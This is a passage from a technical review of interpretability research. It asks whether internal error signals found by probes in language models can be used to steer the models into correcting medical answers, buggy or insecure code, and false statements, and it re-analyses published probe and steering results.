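Liu tried 29 steering configurations, varying the direction, the layer and the strength. The best raised accuracy by 1.8 percentage points (95 percent interval −0.8 to 4.4), and none gave a reliable gain. The worst lowered accuracy by 12.1 points. It steered the model on every question along a direction, shared by all the failure types, that pointed from incorrect to correct answers. The edits were strong enough to affect the output, since 38 to 56 percent of answers changed when Liu reran several of them, often to the same option letter regardless of the question.

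Liu checked that the steering code worked by using it to change how often the model refused prompts. He built a vector from 20 harmless and 20 harmful prompts and tested it on 50 borderline ones. The model refused 4 without steering and up to 9 when pushed toward refusal. It refused seven prompts more often when pushed toward refusal than when pushed toward compliance, and none less often. This makes a software fault an unlikely explanation for the medical result. It doesn't show that the medical edits used suitable layers, because the refusal edits used later layers and higher strengths. Refusing is also a simpler change, because a model can refuse with its first word, while a medical answer may depend on many steps of reasoning.

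Liu argues that the overthinking signal is entangled with the computation of the answer. About 88 percent of the overthinking direction, measured by squared length, lies along the average direction for all the failure types. For the refusal direction, this share is close to zero. Almost any direction unrelated to medical errors would also have a share close to zero, so the contrast is less informative than it looks. When Liu included refusal in the average, the shares were 66 percent for overthinking and 15 percent for refusal.

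Removing the overthinking direction gives stronger evidence, as it broke more answers than it corrected. On a subset of 300 questions, it lowered accuracy by 3.9 points, while removing the worst of ten random directions lowered it by 2.0. Liu gives two explanations that fit equally well. The error signal may share its direction with medical reasoning, or the direction may itself be necessary for correct reasoning. Under either explanation, removing the direction also impairs the model's reasoning.

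An edit that adapted to each case did somewhat better. Liu trained a small nonlinear network to move the activations of overthinking errors toward the average for correct answers. Accuracy rose from 66.8 to 69.7 percent, as the edit corrected 140 wrong answers and made 104 correct ones wrong. The result is encouraging but comes from a single comparison.

Sampling ten answers and taking the most common one raised accuracy more, by 7.4 points, but took ten times the compute. By definition, this corrects overthinking errors on questions the model answers correctly in at least six of ten attempts. It also corrected 18.6 percent of the other errors. Majority voting needs no error detector because the answer comes from the model's other attempts.

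Abstaining from the 40 percent of questions on which a probe rated the model least reliable also raised accuracy on the rest by 5.5 points, to 72.3 percent. On the 1,273 test questions, that avoids about 210 wrong answers and gives up about 300 right ones. This may be acceptable if a doctor can take over the declined questions, but abstaining doesn't correct the model's errors.

### A signal found in almost any set of neurons

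Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Readable but Not Controllable*, looked for individual feed-forward neurons that distinguish wrong medical answers from right ones. They tested three medical models and Llama-3.1-8B on four datasets. With the datasets pooled, their probes reached an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.86, depending on the model. Selecting neurons carefully helped only when the probe used fewer than about 50, and 500 random neurons did almost as well as the best selection.

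Pooling creates a problem, because error rates differ greatly between datasets. Meditron-7B was wrong on 74 percent of the MedQA exam questions but only 5 percent of a set of automatically generated questions. A probe could score well just by recognizing the dataset. The error rates in the paper are enough to calculate how well:

| Model | Probe, datasets pooled | Knowing only the dataset | Probe within MedQA | Probe within MedMCQA |
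|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral-7B | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| Meditron-7B | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| PMC-LLaMA-7B | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.86 |

(All values are AUROCs. MedQA and MedMCQA are sets of exam questions.)

For Meditron and PMC-LLaMA, the probe did hardly better than a detector that used only the dataset each question came from, and within the exam sets it was not far above chance. There was therefore little recognition of errors that could be turned into correction. Llama is a fairer test because its probe also worked well within each exam set.

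The researchers then steered the neurons in each of the 16 combinations of model and dataset. Editing the selected neurons had no reliable advantage over the control edits in any of them. The edits also changed the output very little, by an average of 0.012 for selected neurons and 0.008 for random ones, and increasing their strength didn't improve correctness. Some tests had fewer than 50 wrong answers, too few to detect a modest benefit. The study is good evidence against these particular edits, but it provides less evidence than Liu's about what happens when an edit changes many answers.

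### Why recognition did not lead to correction

These results allow several explanations, and more than one may be true.

Entanglement fits Liu's results best, because removing the overthinking direction and pushing activations along the shared direction both caused specific damage. It also fits the modest success of the nonlinear edit, which could move different activations in different ways.

Redundancy means that the model carries the same signal in many places, so changing one leaves the others intact. Vankadaru and colleagues found the signal spread over many neurons, but this alone doesn't explain their null result, because steering along single directions that run through many neurons at once also failed. Copies of the signal at other layers or tokens could still matter. Liu edited three and five layers together and found no gain, which counts against redundancy as the main obstacle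 in that experiment.

A third possibility is that the signal marks a difficult question or a failing attempt without identifying the right answer. Pushing it toward "correct" would then not give the model that answer. Sadeghi and Becker's experiment is consistent with this explanation, since their vector toward "unknown" produced many abstentions but few corrections. Difficulty alone is unlikely to explain Liu's signal, because that signal was weak before the model began to answer.

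Finally, a probe may detect a feature of the case rather than an error by the model. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) gave models chains of arithmetic problems in which an earlier answer had been replaced with a wrong one. Probes on five model variants detected the replacement with an AUROC above 0.98, but the same probes scored only 0.47 to 0.53 at predicting whether it would spoil the model's final answer. When a program had the model redo the replaced step, the probe flagged 32 to 39 percent of cases, down from 96 to 100 percent, but accuracy did not improve. The researchers did not train a probe directly on the model's failures, so the activations may contain a better predictor.

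This explanation applies most clearly to Basu and colleagues' main probe, which learned to predict the physicians' label. A probe trained on Qwen's failures would have to distinguish the hazards Qwen detects from those it misses. Their vector from missed to detected hazards separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.81, but they seem to have computed this score, too, on the same cases they used to build the vector.

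Looking only at errors can also mislead in another way. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) use a counterexample to show that reading the right answer from a model's activations on its errors doesn't prove that the model discarded it. If a researcher keeps only the wrong answers to yes-or-no questions, the right answer is always the opposite of what the model said, so a probe could find it by reading the model's own answer and reversing it.

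### An experiment to separate the explanations

Questions that a model sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong are the best material, because the case stays the same while the outcome changes. An experimenter could proceed as follows:

1. Train a probe to distinguish right from wrong attempts, and test it on new questions by comparing attempts at the same question. If it scores near chance, earlier probes were probably reading the case or its difficulty.
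2. If the probe succeeds, edit the signal at one layer and read it again at later layers and tokens. If it returns to its old value, the model has other copies or compensates for the edit, and the next test should cover several places at once.
3. If the signal stays changed but accuracy doesn't rise, count how many right answers the edit breaks. More damage than from random vectors of the same size suggests entanglement.
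4. Copy the activation from a right attempt into a wrong attempt at the same question, before the model states its answer. For comparison, copy one from a right attempt at a different question, which may carry a general sign of success but not this answer. If only the first copy repairs the error, the general signal lacked the information needed for the correction.

Liu has done part of the first step. He took 208 questions with both right and wrong attempts and found the direction between the right and wrong attempts. It had a cosine of about 0.4 with his original direction, as did the direction between consistently right and consistently wrong questions. The original direction therefore reflects more than difficulty, although the resemblance was moderate in both cases.

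The failures so far have been in small models and mostly with fixed vectors, often applied at a single layer. They don't show that correction is impossible, or that it would fail in the much larger models now in use. Ravulapalli and Chadha found that steering toward an answer read by a probe, the method Ravulapalli and colleagues had used, helped more as training progressed in two sizes of the open model Pythia. Some edits have also corrected errors in code, where running the program tests the repair directly.

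## Judging the result outside the model: bugs and security flaws in code

Code is a good place to judge an edit to a model because a program passes or fails its tests regardless of what a detector inside the model reads. An engineer can count the programs the edit repairs and the ones it breaks. Published counts range from a small net loss to large gains, but none yet shows whether the gains depend on the model having recognized the bug.

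### Steering Gemma 2 on short Python problems

Tahimic and Cheng (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, searched the base version of Gemma 2 2B for features related to correct code. They used MBPP, a set of about 1,000 short Python problems. Each prompt described a problem and included three tests, and a program counted as correct if it passed all three. The researchers read the activations at the end of the prompt and chose separate features for detection and steering. For detection, they chose features whose strength differed most between problems the model went on to solve and problems it failed. For steering, they chose features that were active much more often in one group than in the other.

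Adding the steering feature's direction repaired 4.04 percent of the failing programs but broke 14.66 percent of the working ones. One repaired program was supposed to count how many times each character occurs in a string. The model's original program set every count to zero, and the one it wrote with the edit counted the characters.

Gemma solved only 29.9 percent of the problems without the edit, so the two percentages apply to groups of very different sizes. Per 100 problems:

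repaired = 70.1 × 0.0404 = 2.83

broken = 29.9 × 0.1466 = 4.38

The edit therefore leaves 1.55 fewer working programs per 100, lowering the pass rate to about 28.4 percent. The reported percentages are consistent with the edit fixing 11 of 272 failing programs and breaking 17 of 116 working ones.

Some of this loss may come from how the researchers chose the steering strength. They picked the strength that repaired the most programs, without subtracting the ones it broke, so a weaker edit might have done better overall. They report that the repair rate is statistically significantly higher than with no steering, but that baseline is easy to beat. Without steering, the failing programs stay the same, so the repair rate is zero by definition.

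They also changed the model's weights so that it could no longer write along the steering direction. This broke 83.6 percent of the working programs, compared with 19.0 percent for removing an unrelated control feature. Many programs turned into comments or empty text. The model evidently needs the direction to produce code at all, a much broader role than telling correct code from incorrect code. Removing the control feature also repaired 5.5 percent of the failing programs, more than the steering did. As with Sadeghi and Becker's random vectors, some errors disappear under almost any disturbance.

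### A high F1 score when most programs fail

Tahimic and Cheng suggest steering only when their detector flags an error, so that steering breaks fewer working programs. They call the detector reliable because its F1 score is 0.821, but its AUROC is only about 0.6.

F1 depends on how common errors are. A detector that flags every program has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the base rate, so its score is:

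F1 when flagging everything = 2 × base rate ÷ (1 + base rate)

Flagging every program as failing would have given an F1 score of 1.402 ÷ 1.701 = 0.824, since 70.1 percent of the programs failed. That is slightly better than the detector's score. The detector's recall of 0.985 and precision of 0.703 mean it flagged about 268 of the 272 failing programs and 113 of the 116 working ones. On the chat version of the model, whose programs fail less often, the detector scored 0.772 and flagging everything would have scored 0.762.

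A gate built on this detector would leave only about three of the 116 working programs unedited. If the repair and damage rates stayed the same among flagged programs, the gate would have to flag failing programs at least 1.55 times as often as working ones to avoid a net loss, but it flags them only 1.01 times as often. A stricter cutoff might reach the required ratio, but it would miss more of the failing programs. Even a perfect gate would add fewer than three working programs per 100, because the edit repairs so few failing programs.

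The same check is useful for other bug detectors. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful for Java Function Bug Detection?*, Melo, Mamede and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on autoencoder features from two small models. Their data paired each buggy function with its corrected version, so half the functions had bugs and flagging every function would score 0.67. The best classifier scored 0.89 on one set of real bugs, a clear improvement, although the test set had only about 36 functions. On artificially inserted bugs, the best score was 0.67, the same as flagging every function.

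### Recognizing a difficult problem or a faulty program

Tahimic and Cheng's detector reads the activations before the model has written any code, so there is no bug to recognize yet, and the detector can only estimate whether the model is likely to fail. Such estimates can be quite accurate. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.842 for a small Qwen3 model on programming problems, after removing the effect of prompt length. The study was also meant to estimate a direction leading from failed attempts to successful repairs, but the model repaired its own code too rarely.

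A bug detector can look better than it is if it predicts failure from the problem alone. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a hard problem and nine fail, then makes ten at an easy problem and one fails. A detector that flags every attempt at the hard problem and none at the easy one has a recall of 90 percent, a false-alarm rate of 10 percent and an AUROC of 0.9, even though it cannot distinguish faulty programs from correct ones within either problem.

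In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) measured how much of a probe's success comes from this. They had Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b write up to ten programs for each problem, in Python, C++ and Java. They calculated the AUROC once over all programs and once over only pairs of programs for the same problem.

| Where the probe reads | Qwen3-Coder, all programs | Qwen3-Coder, same problem | gpt-oss, all programs | gpt-oss, same problem |
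|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of the problem, before any code | 0.891 | 0.514 | 0.720 | 0.524 |
| End of the written code | 0.895 | 0.620 | 0.864 | 0.781 |
| When asked whether the code is correct | 0.886 | 0.553 | 0.851 | 0.772 |

For Qwen3-Coder, reading the finished program added almost nothing to the overall score, and the probe was only a little better than chance at choosing between two attempts at the same problem. The probe on gpt-oss recognized faulty programs, but its same-problem score fell from 0.78 to 0.62 when the researchers trained it on one programming language and tested it on another. Campos and colleagues recommend using such signals to decide which problems need testing, and advise against using them to choose among candidate programs.

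They also trained a method to find six directions that determine whether the model answers "yes" or "no" when asked if a program is correct. At some layers of gpt-oss, copying the values along these directions from one program's activation into another's produced the intended answer in 91 to 95 percent of cases. But when tested on a new language, a probe on the same six directions at those layers was barely better than chance at predicting whether the model's answer was right. Like lowering Sonnet's code error feature, this edit changes what the model says about a program without changing the program.

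### Gains and losses from a correctness direction

*Interpreting Code Correctness in Language Models through Activation Steering*, presented in 2026 at the machine learning conference ICML, reports much better steering results. The researchers extracted a correctness direction from the 1.5 and 7 billion parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Coder and added it while the models solved problems from MBPP+, a version of MBPP with more tests. Pass@1, the share of problems solved in a single attempt, rose by up to 15.6 percent in the smaller model and 11.0 percent in the larger one. Subtracting the direction lowered it by up to 12.9 and 11.7 percent, respectively.

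These gains measure something different from Tahimic and Cheng's 4.04 percent, which covers only programs that failed before the edit. When pass@1 covers every problem, each program the edit breaks lowers it, so a rise is a net gain. The size of the gain depends on whether the percentages are percentage points or relative changes. For a model that solves 60 of 100 problems, an 11 percent rise could mean 11 more solved problems or fewer than 7. "As much as" also indicates that the figure is the best result from several settings, which tends to overstate what the same edit would achieve on new problems.

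The models may explain some of the difference. Qwen2.5-Coder specializes in code and was trained to follow instructions, while Tahimic and Cheng mainly steered a small general-purpose base model that failed most of the problems. A more capable model may have more failures that slight steering can correct. The studies also used different directions, one taken from a single autoencoder feature and the other from a contrast between correct and incorrect code. Deciding between these explanations would require testing both directions in the same model, at strengths chosen by the same rule.

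Contrasting correct and incorrect code does not guarantee a useful direction. Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, tested such a contrast in DiffuCoder-7B, a diffusion language model. This kind of model starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over several rounds, so a warning about one part of the program can come while other parts are still blank. Probes on the model scored the working program above a version with a small bug inserted by the researchers, such as `<=` in place of `<`, in 67 to 69 percent of comparisons on two benchmarks.

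The researchers then steered along the probe's direction:

| Edit to DiffuCoder | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| None | 43.3% |
| Ten random directions, average | 42.9% |
| Toward "passing" | 38.8% |
| Toward "failing" | 29.8% |

In a second test on 30 problems, the model solved 15 without an edit, 14 when pushed toward "passing" and 5 when pushed toward "failing". Steering only the blanks that the model had not yet filled left the total at 15. Steering could have fixed several solutions and broken as many others, which the totals would not show, and 30 problems are too few to rule out a modest gain.

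Random directions did little harm, so the damage from pushing toward "failing" is specific to the probe's direction. But breaking a working program is easier than repairing a faulty one, so the ICML study's losses under subtraction are weaker evidence than its gains. Miglani and colleagues suggest that a single verdict is too coarse for repair. Faulty programs may need a different loop condition, a missing line, or a different algorithm, but the researchers count them all as "failing" when they compute the direction.

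### Recovering a prediction the model had already made

Steering is more likely to work when the model is known to have the right answer. Lucchetti and Guha (2024), in *Understanding How CodeLLMs (Mis)Predict Types with Activation Steering*, set up such a case using type prediction, in which a model fills in a label such as `int` or `str` for the kind of value a variable holds. They started with real Python and TypeScript programs for which StarCoderBase, an open code model, predicted the correct label. They then made changes that don't affect how the program runs, such as renaming variables or deleting other labels, until the model predicted the wrong label. In one program, renaming `config` to `__tmp0` changed the prediction from `dict` to `Repository`.

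The steering vector was the average activation before these changes minus the average after them. The researchers added it at the last token of the prompt, in five neighboring layers, and tested it on programs they had not used to build it.

| Change to the Python program | Correct with the steering vector | Correct with a random vector |
|---|---|---|
| Types renamed | 90% | 10% |
| Labels removed | 48% | 20% |
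| Variables renamed | 24% | 17% |
| All kinds of change | 36% | 16% |

(Results for the version with one billion parameters. Without steering, it got all of these wrong.)

One fixed vector restored many different labels, so it cannot have contained the labels themselves. It probably helped the model resume a computation that the odd names had disrupted. A vector built from TypeScript programs also corrected 85 percent of the Python cases with renamed types, so it probably did more than undo a superficial change in the text. On the renamed types, steering did about as well as retraining the model for the task. In the final version of the paper, Lucchetti and Guha (2025) extended the results to five models and concluded that the mechanism for predicting types often fails to activate on unusual programs.

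Recovery was much weaker for renamed variables. A name like `count` suggests a number, so renaming it removes a clue, and the vector cannot replace that clue. The experiment did not measure whether the edit breaks correct answers, because the model had answered every test case wrongly. It shows that a fixed edit can restore an answer the model is able to compute. It does not show whether the model had recognized its mistake, because it did not use an error detector.

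### Detecting security flaws

A program can pass every functional test and still have a security flaw. *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities* (Sternfeld, Dolamic and Kucharavy, 2026) uses a benchmark that gives each task two sets of tests, one for what the program should do and one for a particular security flaw. Qwen3-Coder-30B wrote working Python programs for 88 percent of the tasks, but programs that were both working and secure for only 56 percent. Security tests alone are not enough either, because a program that does nothing can pass them.

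The researchers made small random changes to the prompts and trained probes to predict, before the model wrote any code, whether the code would work and be secure. Changing "otherwise," to "otherwiseV" in one prompt made DeepSeek-Coder-33B leave out a check that had kept an archive from writing files outside its folder. The probes did better on flaws caused by a missing input check (average AUROC 0.753) than on flaws caused by one bad choice, such as a weak encryption method (0.674). The second kind may depend on a decision the model makes only when it reaches the relevant line. As with factual errors, a single recall figure for all security flaws would hide differences between kinds.

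*Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* (Wiryadi, 2026) tests whether a probe can recognize kinds of flaw absent from its training data. Wiryadi trained probes on four kinds of flaw in Python and tested them on publicly disclosed vulnerabilities of other kinds. In 147 cases, the fix changed a single function. Across five open models, the probes scored the vulnerable function above its fixed version in 61 to 67 percent of these cases, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

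Asking the same models for a verdict worked less well than probing them. They gave both functions the same written verdict in 72 to 97 percent of cases. Wiryadi also compared the probabilities that the models gave to "yes" and "no", which can differ even when the written answer does not. When the models reasoned step by step before the verdict, these probabilities ranked the vulnerable function higher in 45 to 58 percent of cases. The probe did better than this in every model, but the difference was statistically significant in only one of the five. The evidence that the probes detect something is good, but it is weaker for the claim that they detect more than careful questioning would.

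The probe only had to choose between a vulnerable function and its fix, whereas a gate needs one cutoff for all functions. Wiryadi identifies finding such a cutoff as the main step toward practical use. He did not edit the models, so his results don't show whether the signal could help them write safer code.

### Steering toward secure code

Yan and Yao (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation*, tested detection and steering in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They collected 9,342 pairs of secure and insecure programs the model had written, covering five kinds of flaw. They labeled the programs using CodeQL, which looks for known insecure patterns without running the program.

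The researchers ranked the model's attention heads in two ways. The first ranking used the accuracy of a probe on each head's output. The second measured each head's effect on the model's preference for secure code:

preference = average log-probability per token of the secure program − that of the insecure program

effect of a head = preference with the head's output set to zero − preference with the head intact

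A negative effect means that the head normally favors secure code. The two rankings were unrelated, with correlations between −0.07 and 0.02. The most influential head for each kind of flaw ranked between 64th and 249th by probe accuracy. However, the researchers measured effects for just 256 of the 1,024 heads, those with the most accurate probes, so the result shows only that probe accuracy does not identify the influential heads within this group.

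They then added the average difference between secure and insecure code at heads chosen by each ranking. Steering the influential heads made the code more secure but often less correct. So they built a second direction from pairs of programs that both passed CodeQL's security checks, only one of which worked. They added this direction at the heads that most influenced correctness.

| Flaw | No edit | Heads chosen by probe | Heads chosen by effect | Correctness direction added |
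|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe deserialization | 64.7 / 58.8 | 23.5 / 70.6 | 19.6 / 54.9 | 0.0 / 94.1 |
| Cross-site scripting | 54.9 / 90.2 | 52.9 / 90.2 | 17.6 / 78.4 | 3.9 / 82.3 |
| Code injection | 51.0 / 25.5 | 45.1 / 25.5 | 33.3 / 9.8 | 37.2 / 27.5 |
| Path traversal | 32.9 / 72.9 | 34.3 / 77.1 | 27.1 / 54.3 | 30.0 / 61.4 |
| Missing certificate checks | 5.9 / 41.2 | 9.8 / 55.2 | 7.8 / 60.8 | 7.8 / 60.8 |

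(Each cell gives the percentage of programs that CodeQL flagged as insecure, then the percentage judged to work correctly.)

The edit worked most clearly on unsafe deserialization, in which a program rebuilds stored objects in a way that lets a malicious file run commands. CodeQL flagged 33 of 51 programs without the edit and none when the edit used both directions. The choice of heads mattered less here than for cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's text runs as code in a visitor's browser. No version of the edit clearly helped with path traversal, in which an attacker uses a crafted file name to reach files outside the permitted folder.

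These differences may arise because the repairs for some flaws are more alike than the repairs for others. Programmers usually fix unsafe deserialization by replacing one dangerous function with a safer one, and the training pairs for this flaw were nearly uniform. A fixed vector can supply that repair because almost every program needs the same one. The fixes in the code injection pairs also replaced dangerous functions, but a wider variety of them, and steering helped less. For path traversal, the most common label for the type of fix was "unclear". Five kinds of flaw are too few to establish the pattern, but it fits the limit on fixed vectors described earlier.

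The figure of zero may be too low, because CodeQL misses some flaws and nobody has measured how many it misses in these programs. The researchers also used CodeQL to label the programs from which they built the vector. If it misses some insecure pattern, programs with that pattern count as secure in training, and the vector may push the model toward a pattern that CodeQL will miss again in testing. The same concern applies to correctness, because the researchers used GPT-4.1 to judge programs both when they built the second direction and when they tested it. However, results from the benchmark's own tests, which are available for three kinds of flaw, changed in the same direction as GPT-4.1's judgments. Even if CodeQL missed nothing, zero out of 51 would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 7 percent.

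Yan and Yao also used the test questions to choose the best settings for each method. With settings chosen on separate data, the combined edit still beat the unedited model on four of the five flaws. The combined edit also worked in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, where unsafe deserialization fell from 35.3 to 11.8 percent.

To combine security and correctness in one score, they multiply the share of correct programs by the share that CodeQL did not flag. This product equals the share of programs that are both correct and unflagged only if correctness is independent of whether CodeQL flags a program. For cross-site scripting without an edit, the product is 40.7 percent, but the true share could be anywhere from 35.3 to 45.1 percent. Sternfeld and colleagues avoid this problem by running both kinds of test on each program and counting those that pass both.

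Security and correctness need to be measured together. A prompt that lists common mistakes reduced unsafe deserialization to 11.8 percent, but the share of correct programs also fell, from 58.8 to 15.7 percent.

### An experiment with seeded bugs

These experiments don't show whether recognition helps an edit repair code, because none of them compares repair rates for errors the model detected and errors it missed. Tahimic and Cheng, Miglani and colleagues, and Yan and Yao count repairs of both kinds of error together, and the gains in the ICML study are also in overall pass rates. Campos and colleagues and Wiryadi measure detection but don't try to repair code. Lucchetti and Guha correct errors without measuring whether the model had detected them.

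Inserting bugs into working programs would make the comparison possible, because the experimenter would know what is wrong with each program and have a working version of it. Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026) have already built a suitable set of faulty programs in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*. Their software makes one small change to a working solution, such as replacing `==` with `!=`, deleting a statement or returning nothing. They tested every altered program and kept only the ones that failed, which gave them 27,928 faulty programs from BigCodeBench, a set of practical Python tasks, and 4,566 from the simpler HumanEval.

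Their results also show the main weakness of seeded bugs, which is that a direction fitted to them can fail to identify correct code among independently written programs. A direction fitted to the BigCodeBench pairs distinguished new originals from their altered versions with 83.3 percent accuracy. But when used to pick the correct program from four independently written candidates, it succeeded only 19.6 percent of the time, below the 25 percent expected from guessing. A direction fitted to ordinary failed attempts succeeded 56.7 percent of the time. On HumanEval the gap was much smaller, with 47.6 percent for the seeded-bug direction and 52.8 percent for the one fitted to failed attempts.

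Part of the BigCodeBench failure came from choosing the wrong layer. Accuracy rose to 32.9 percent when the researchers chose the layer using the benchmark itself. Adding rewritten versions of the faulty programs, with new variable names but the same bug, made almost no difference. Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that spotting a small fault in an otherwise finished solution is a different task from judging an independent attempt. A model may therefore detect a bug someone planted but miss bugs in code it wrote itself. Simhi and colleagues found something similar with prewritten wrong answers to factual questions.

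An experiment on whether recognition matters could proceed as follows:

1. Insert one bug into each of many working programs and keep the versions that fail. Collect the model's own failed attempts at the same problems as a second set.
2. Run every program through the unedited model and record the detector's score. Choose the cutoff on other problems, for example so that it flags 10 percent of working programs, and sort the bugs into detected and missed.
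3. Ask the unedited model to repair each program after telling it which line is wrong. This measures how hard each bug is to repair once the model no longer has to find it.
4. Without giving the location, have the model rewrite each program with no edit, with a constant edit, and with a random vector that has the same side effect on unrelated text. Do the same for the working originals, to count how many programs each edit breaks.
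5. Score every rewritten program with tests that neither the model nor the detector has seen.

The constant edit provides the main comparison, since a hard gate leaves missed bugs alone by design. The third step matters because detected bugs may be easier to repair. A deleted return statement, for example, is probably easier to notice and to fix than an error in a formula. The experimenter should therefore compare detected and missed bugs that the model repairs about equally often when given their location.

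Hidden tests are needed because a model can write a program that handles only the visible examples. Tahimic and Cheng put the three scoring tests in the prompt, and their steering increased the model's attention to them. With seeded bugs, the experimenter can also run the original and rewritten programs on thousands of random inputs and compare the outputs. For security flaws, the tests should include an actual attack as well as ordinary use, and the evaluation should not rely only on the tool that labeled the training data.

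The experiment would need far more repairs than Tahimic and Cheng's 11. It would need about 430 bugs in each group to have an 80 percent chance of distinguishing a repair rate of 10 percent from one of 5 percent, and more if many of the bugs came from the same few programs.

| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| The edit beats the random vector on detected bugs but not on missed ones | The edit probably works through recognition |
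| It beats the random vector by a similar amount on both | The edit helps without the detector having to flag the bug |
| The edit and the random vector repair equally many | The repairs come from disturbing the model |
| Detected bugs have more repairs even without an edit, and the edit adds the same to both groups | The model handles these bugs better anyway, and the edit does not depend on detection |

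A positive result on seeded bugs would apply to repairing existing code. To learn whether an edit also prevents mistakes in code the model writes from scratch, the experimenter would have to find the same pattern among the model's own failed attempts. The experimenter would sort these by comparing attempts at the same problem.

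## Checking what a truthfulness direction tracks

A program's tests can reveal a bug that nobody had noticed, but most statements have no such test. Researchers looking for a direction that separates true statements from false ones usually start from statements that people have labeled. When people can label a statement confidently, its truth tends to coincide with what the model represents as true, what most people say, and what a speaker in the text believes. A direction fitted to "The city of Paris is in France" and its false variants could track any of these four.

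A model's belief here means the answer it gives consistently under neutral instructions, with no incentive to answer otherwise. This follows von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, who check for it by sampling five answers to each question. To tell the four apart, an experimenter needs false statements on which they disagree:

| False statement | Score if the direction tracks truth | Model's belief | What most people say | Speaker's belief |
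|---|---|---|---|---|
| A misconception the model doesn't share, such as "Medieval scholars thought the Earth was flat" | Low | Low | High | No speaker |
| A rare error that the model learned in training | Low | High | Low | No speaker |
| "She is the minister", when she left office after the model's training | Low | High | Low, once the news has spread | No speaker |
| "The Earth is flat", said by a flat-earther | Low | Low | Low | High |

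The experimenter also needs the true counterpart of each statement, because a direction that gives everything a low score would appear to track truth.

### Searching for consistency without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to avoid human labels, which can contain human errors. Their method, contrast-consistent search, has four steps:

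1. Write out each yes-or-no question twice, for example "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Record the model's activations on both versions. Subtract the average "Yes" activation from the first group and the average "No" activation from the second, so that the probe can't simply read the last word.
3. Train a linear probe to give each version a probability of being true, making this loss as small as possible:

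   loss = (p_yes − (1 − p_no))² + (the smaller of p_yes and p_no)²

4. Answer "Yes" if the average of p_yes and 1 − p_no is above 0.5.

The first term penalizes the two probabilities for not adding up to 1. The second keeps the probe from outputting 0.5 for everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. A probe whose answers are all backwards can have an equally low loss, so the researchers used either the original or the reversed answers, whichever were more accurate, which made 50 percent the lowest possible accuracy.

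Averaged over five models and ten datasets, the method answered 71.2 percent of questions correctly, compared with 67.2 percent for the models' own answers and 83.7 percent for a probe trained with labels. The researchers also tested prompts that began with wrongly answered questions. UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while the method's accuracy on that model rose from 82.1 to 83.8 percent. This suggested that the method could detect what a model represented as true even when its output differed. However, the prefix did not mislead most of the other models, so the evidence comes mainly from UnifiedQA.

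Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that many features other than knowledge can minimize the consistency loss. A probe can track any yes-or-no feature of a question, such as whether it contains the word "banana". If the probe gives p_yes = 1 and p_no = 0 when the feature is present, and the reverse when it is absent, both terms of the loss are zero. They also proved that, for a symmetric version of the loss, replacing every p with 1 − p on any chosen set of questions leaves the loss unchanged, so these replacements can turn any probe into any other classifier.

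The proofs show that such probes exist, but not that training finds them. To test this, the researchers added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews and applied the method to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. The probes' accuracy at telling whether a review was positive fell to chance, and many probes identified the added word perfectly. When the prompt instead gave the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes predicted her opinion.

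The Alice result is ambiguous, partly because the prompt said that everyone copies her answers, which made her opinion a good guide to the next word. The researchers also note that the probe may only have detected whether two words in the prompt matched. In a subtler version, the prompt showed Alice answering wrongly about companies because she dislikes capitalism, but didn't give her answer to the current question. Almost half of the probes predicted the wrong answer she would be expected to give about a company.

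Burns argued in 2022 that only a few features would behave like truth, so a researcher could list them and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues expect many such features, because a model that predicts internet text benefits from tracking the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people. They didn't count these features, but their experiments show that a low loss can't identify which one represents the model's own knowledge.

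Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, found a simpler failure, in which a probe learned to detect negation. On simple statements and their negations, probes on LLaMA-30B reached a low loss but were only 50 to 57 percent accurate. The last-layer probe gave sentences without "not" an average probability of 0.97 and sentences with it 0.04. They accept that a better way of removing the effect of wording might fix this, but argue that consistency still could not isolate truth, because the probability that a statement is "true and commonly believed" and the probability that it is not also add up to 1. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) makes a similar point about the method in practice, that once the most prominent difference between the two versions is removed, the next most prominent one may not be knowledge.

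### Mean differences and two-way interventions

Training with labels rules out features like "banana", but not every feature that could be mistaken for truth. Levinstein and Herrmann also trained probes with labels, using small neural networks. These were 81 to 83 percent accurate on scientific facts from a topic absent from their training data, but only 37 to 41 percent accurate on negated versions of such facts. Adding the original facts and negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts to only 53 to 60 percent.

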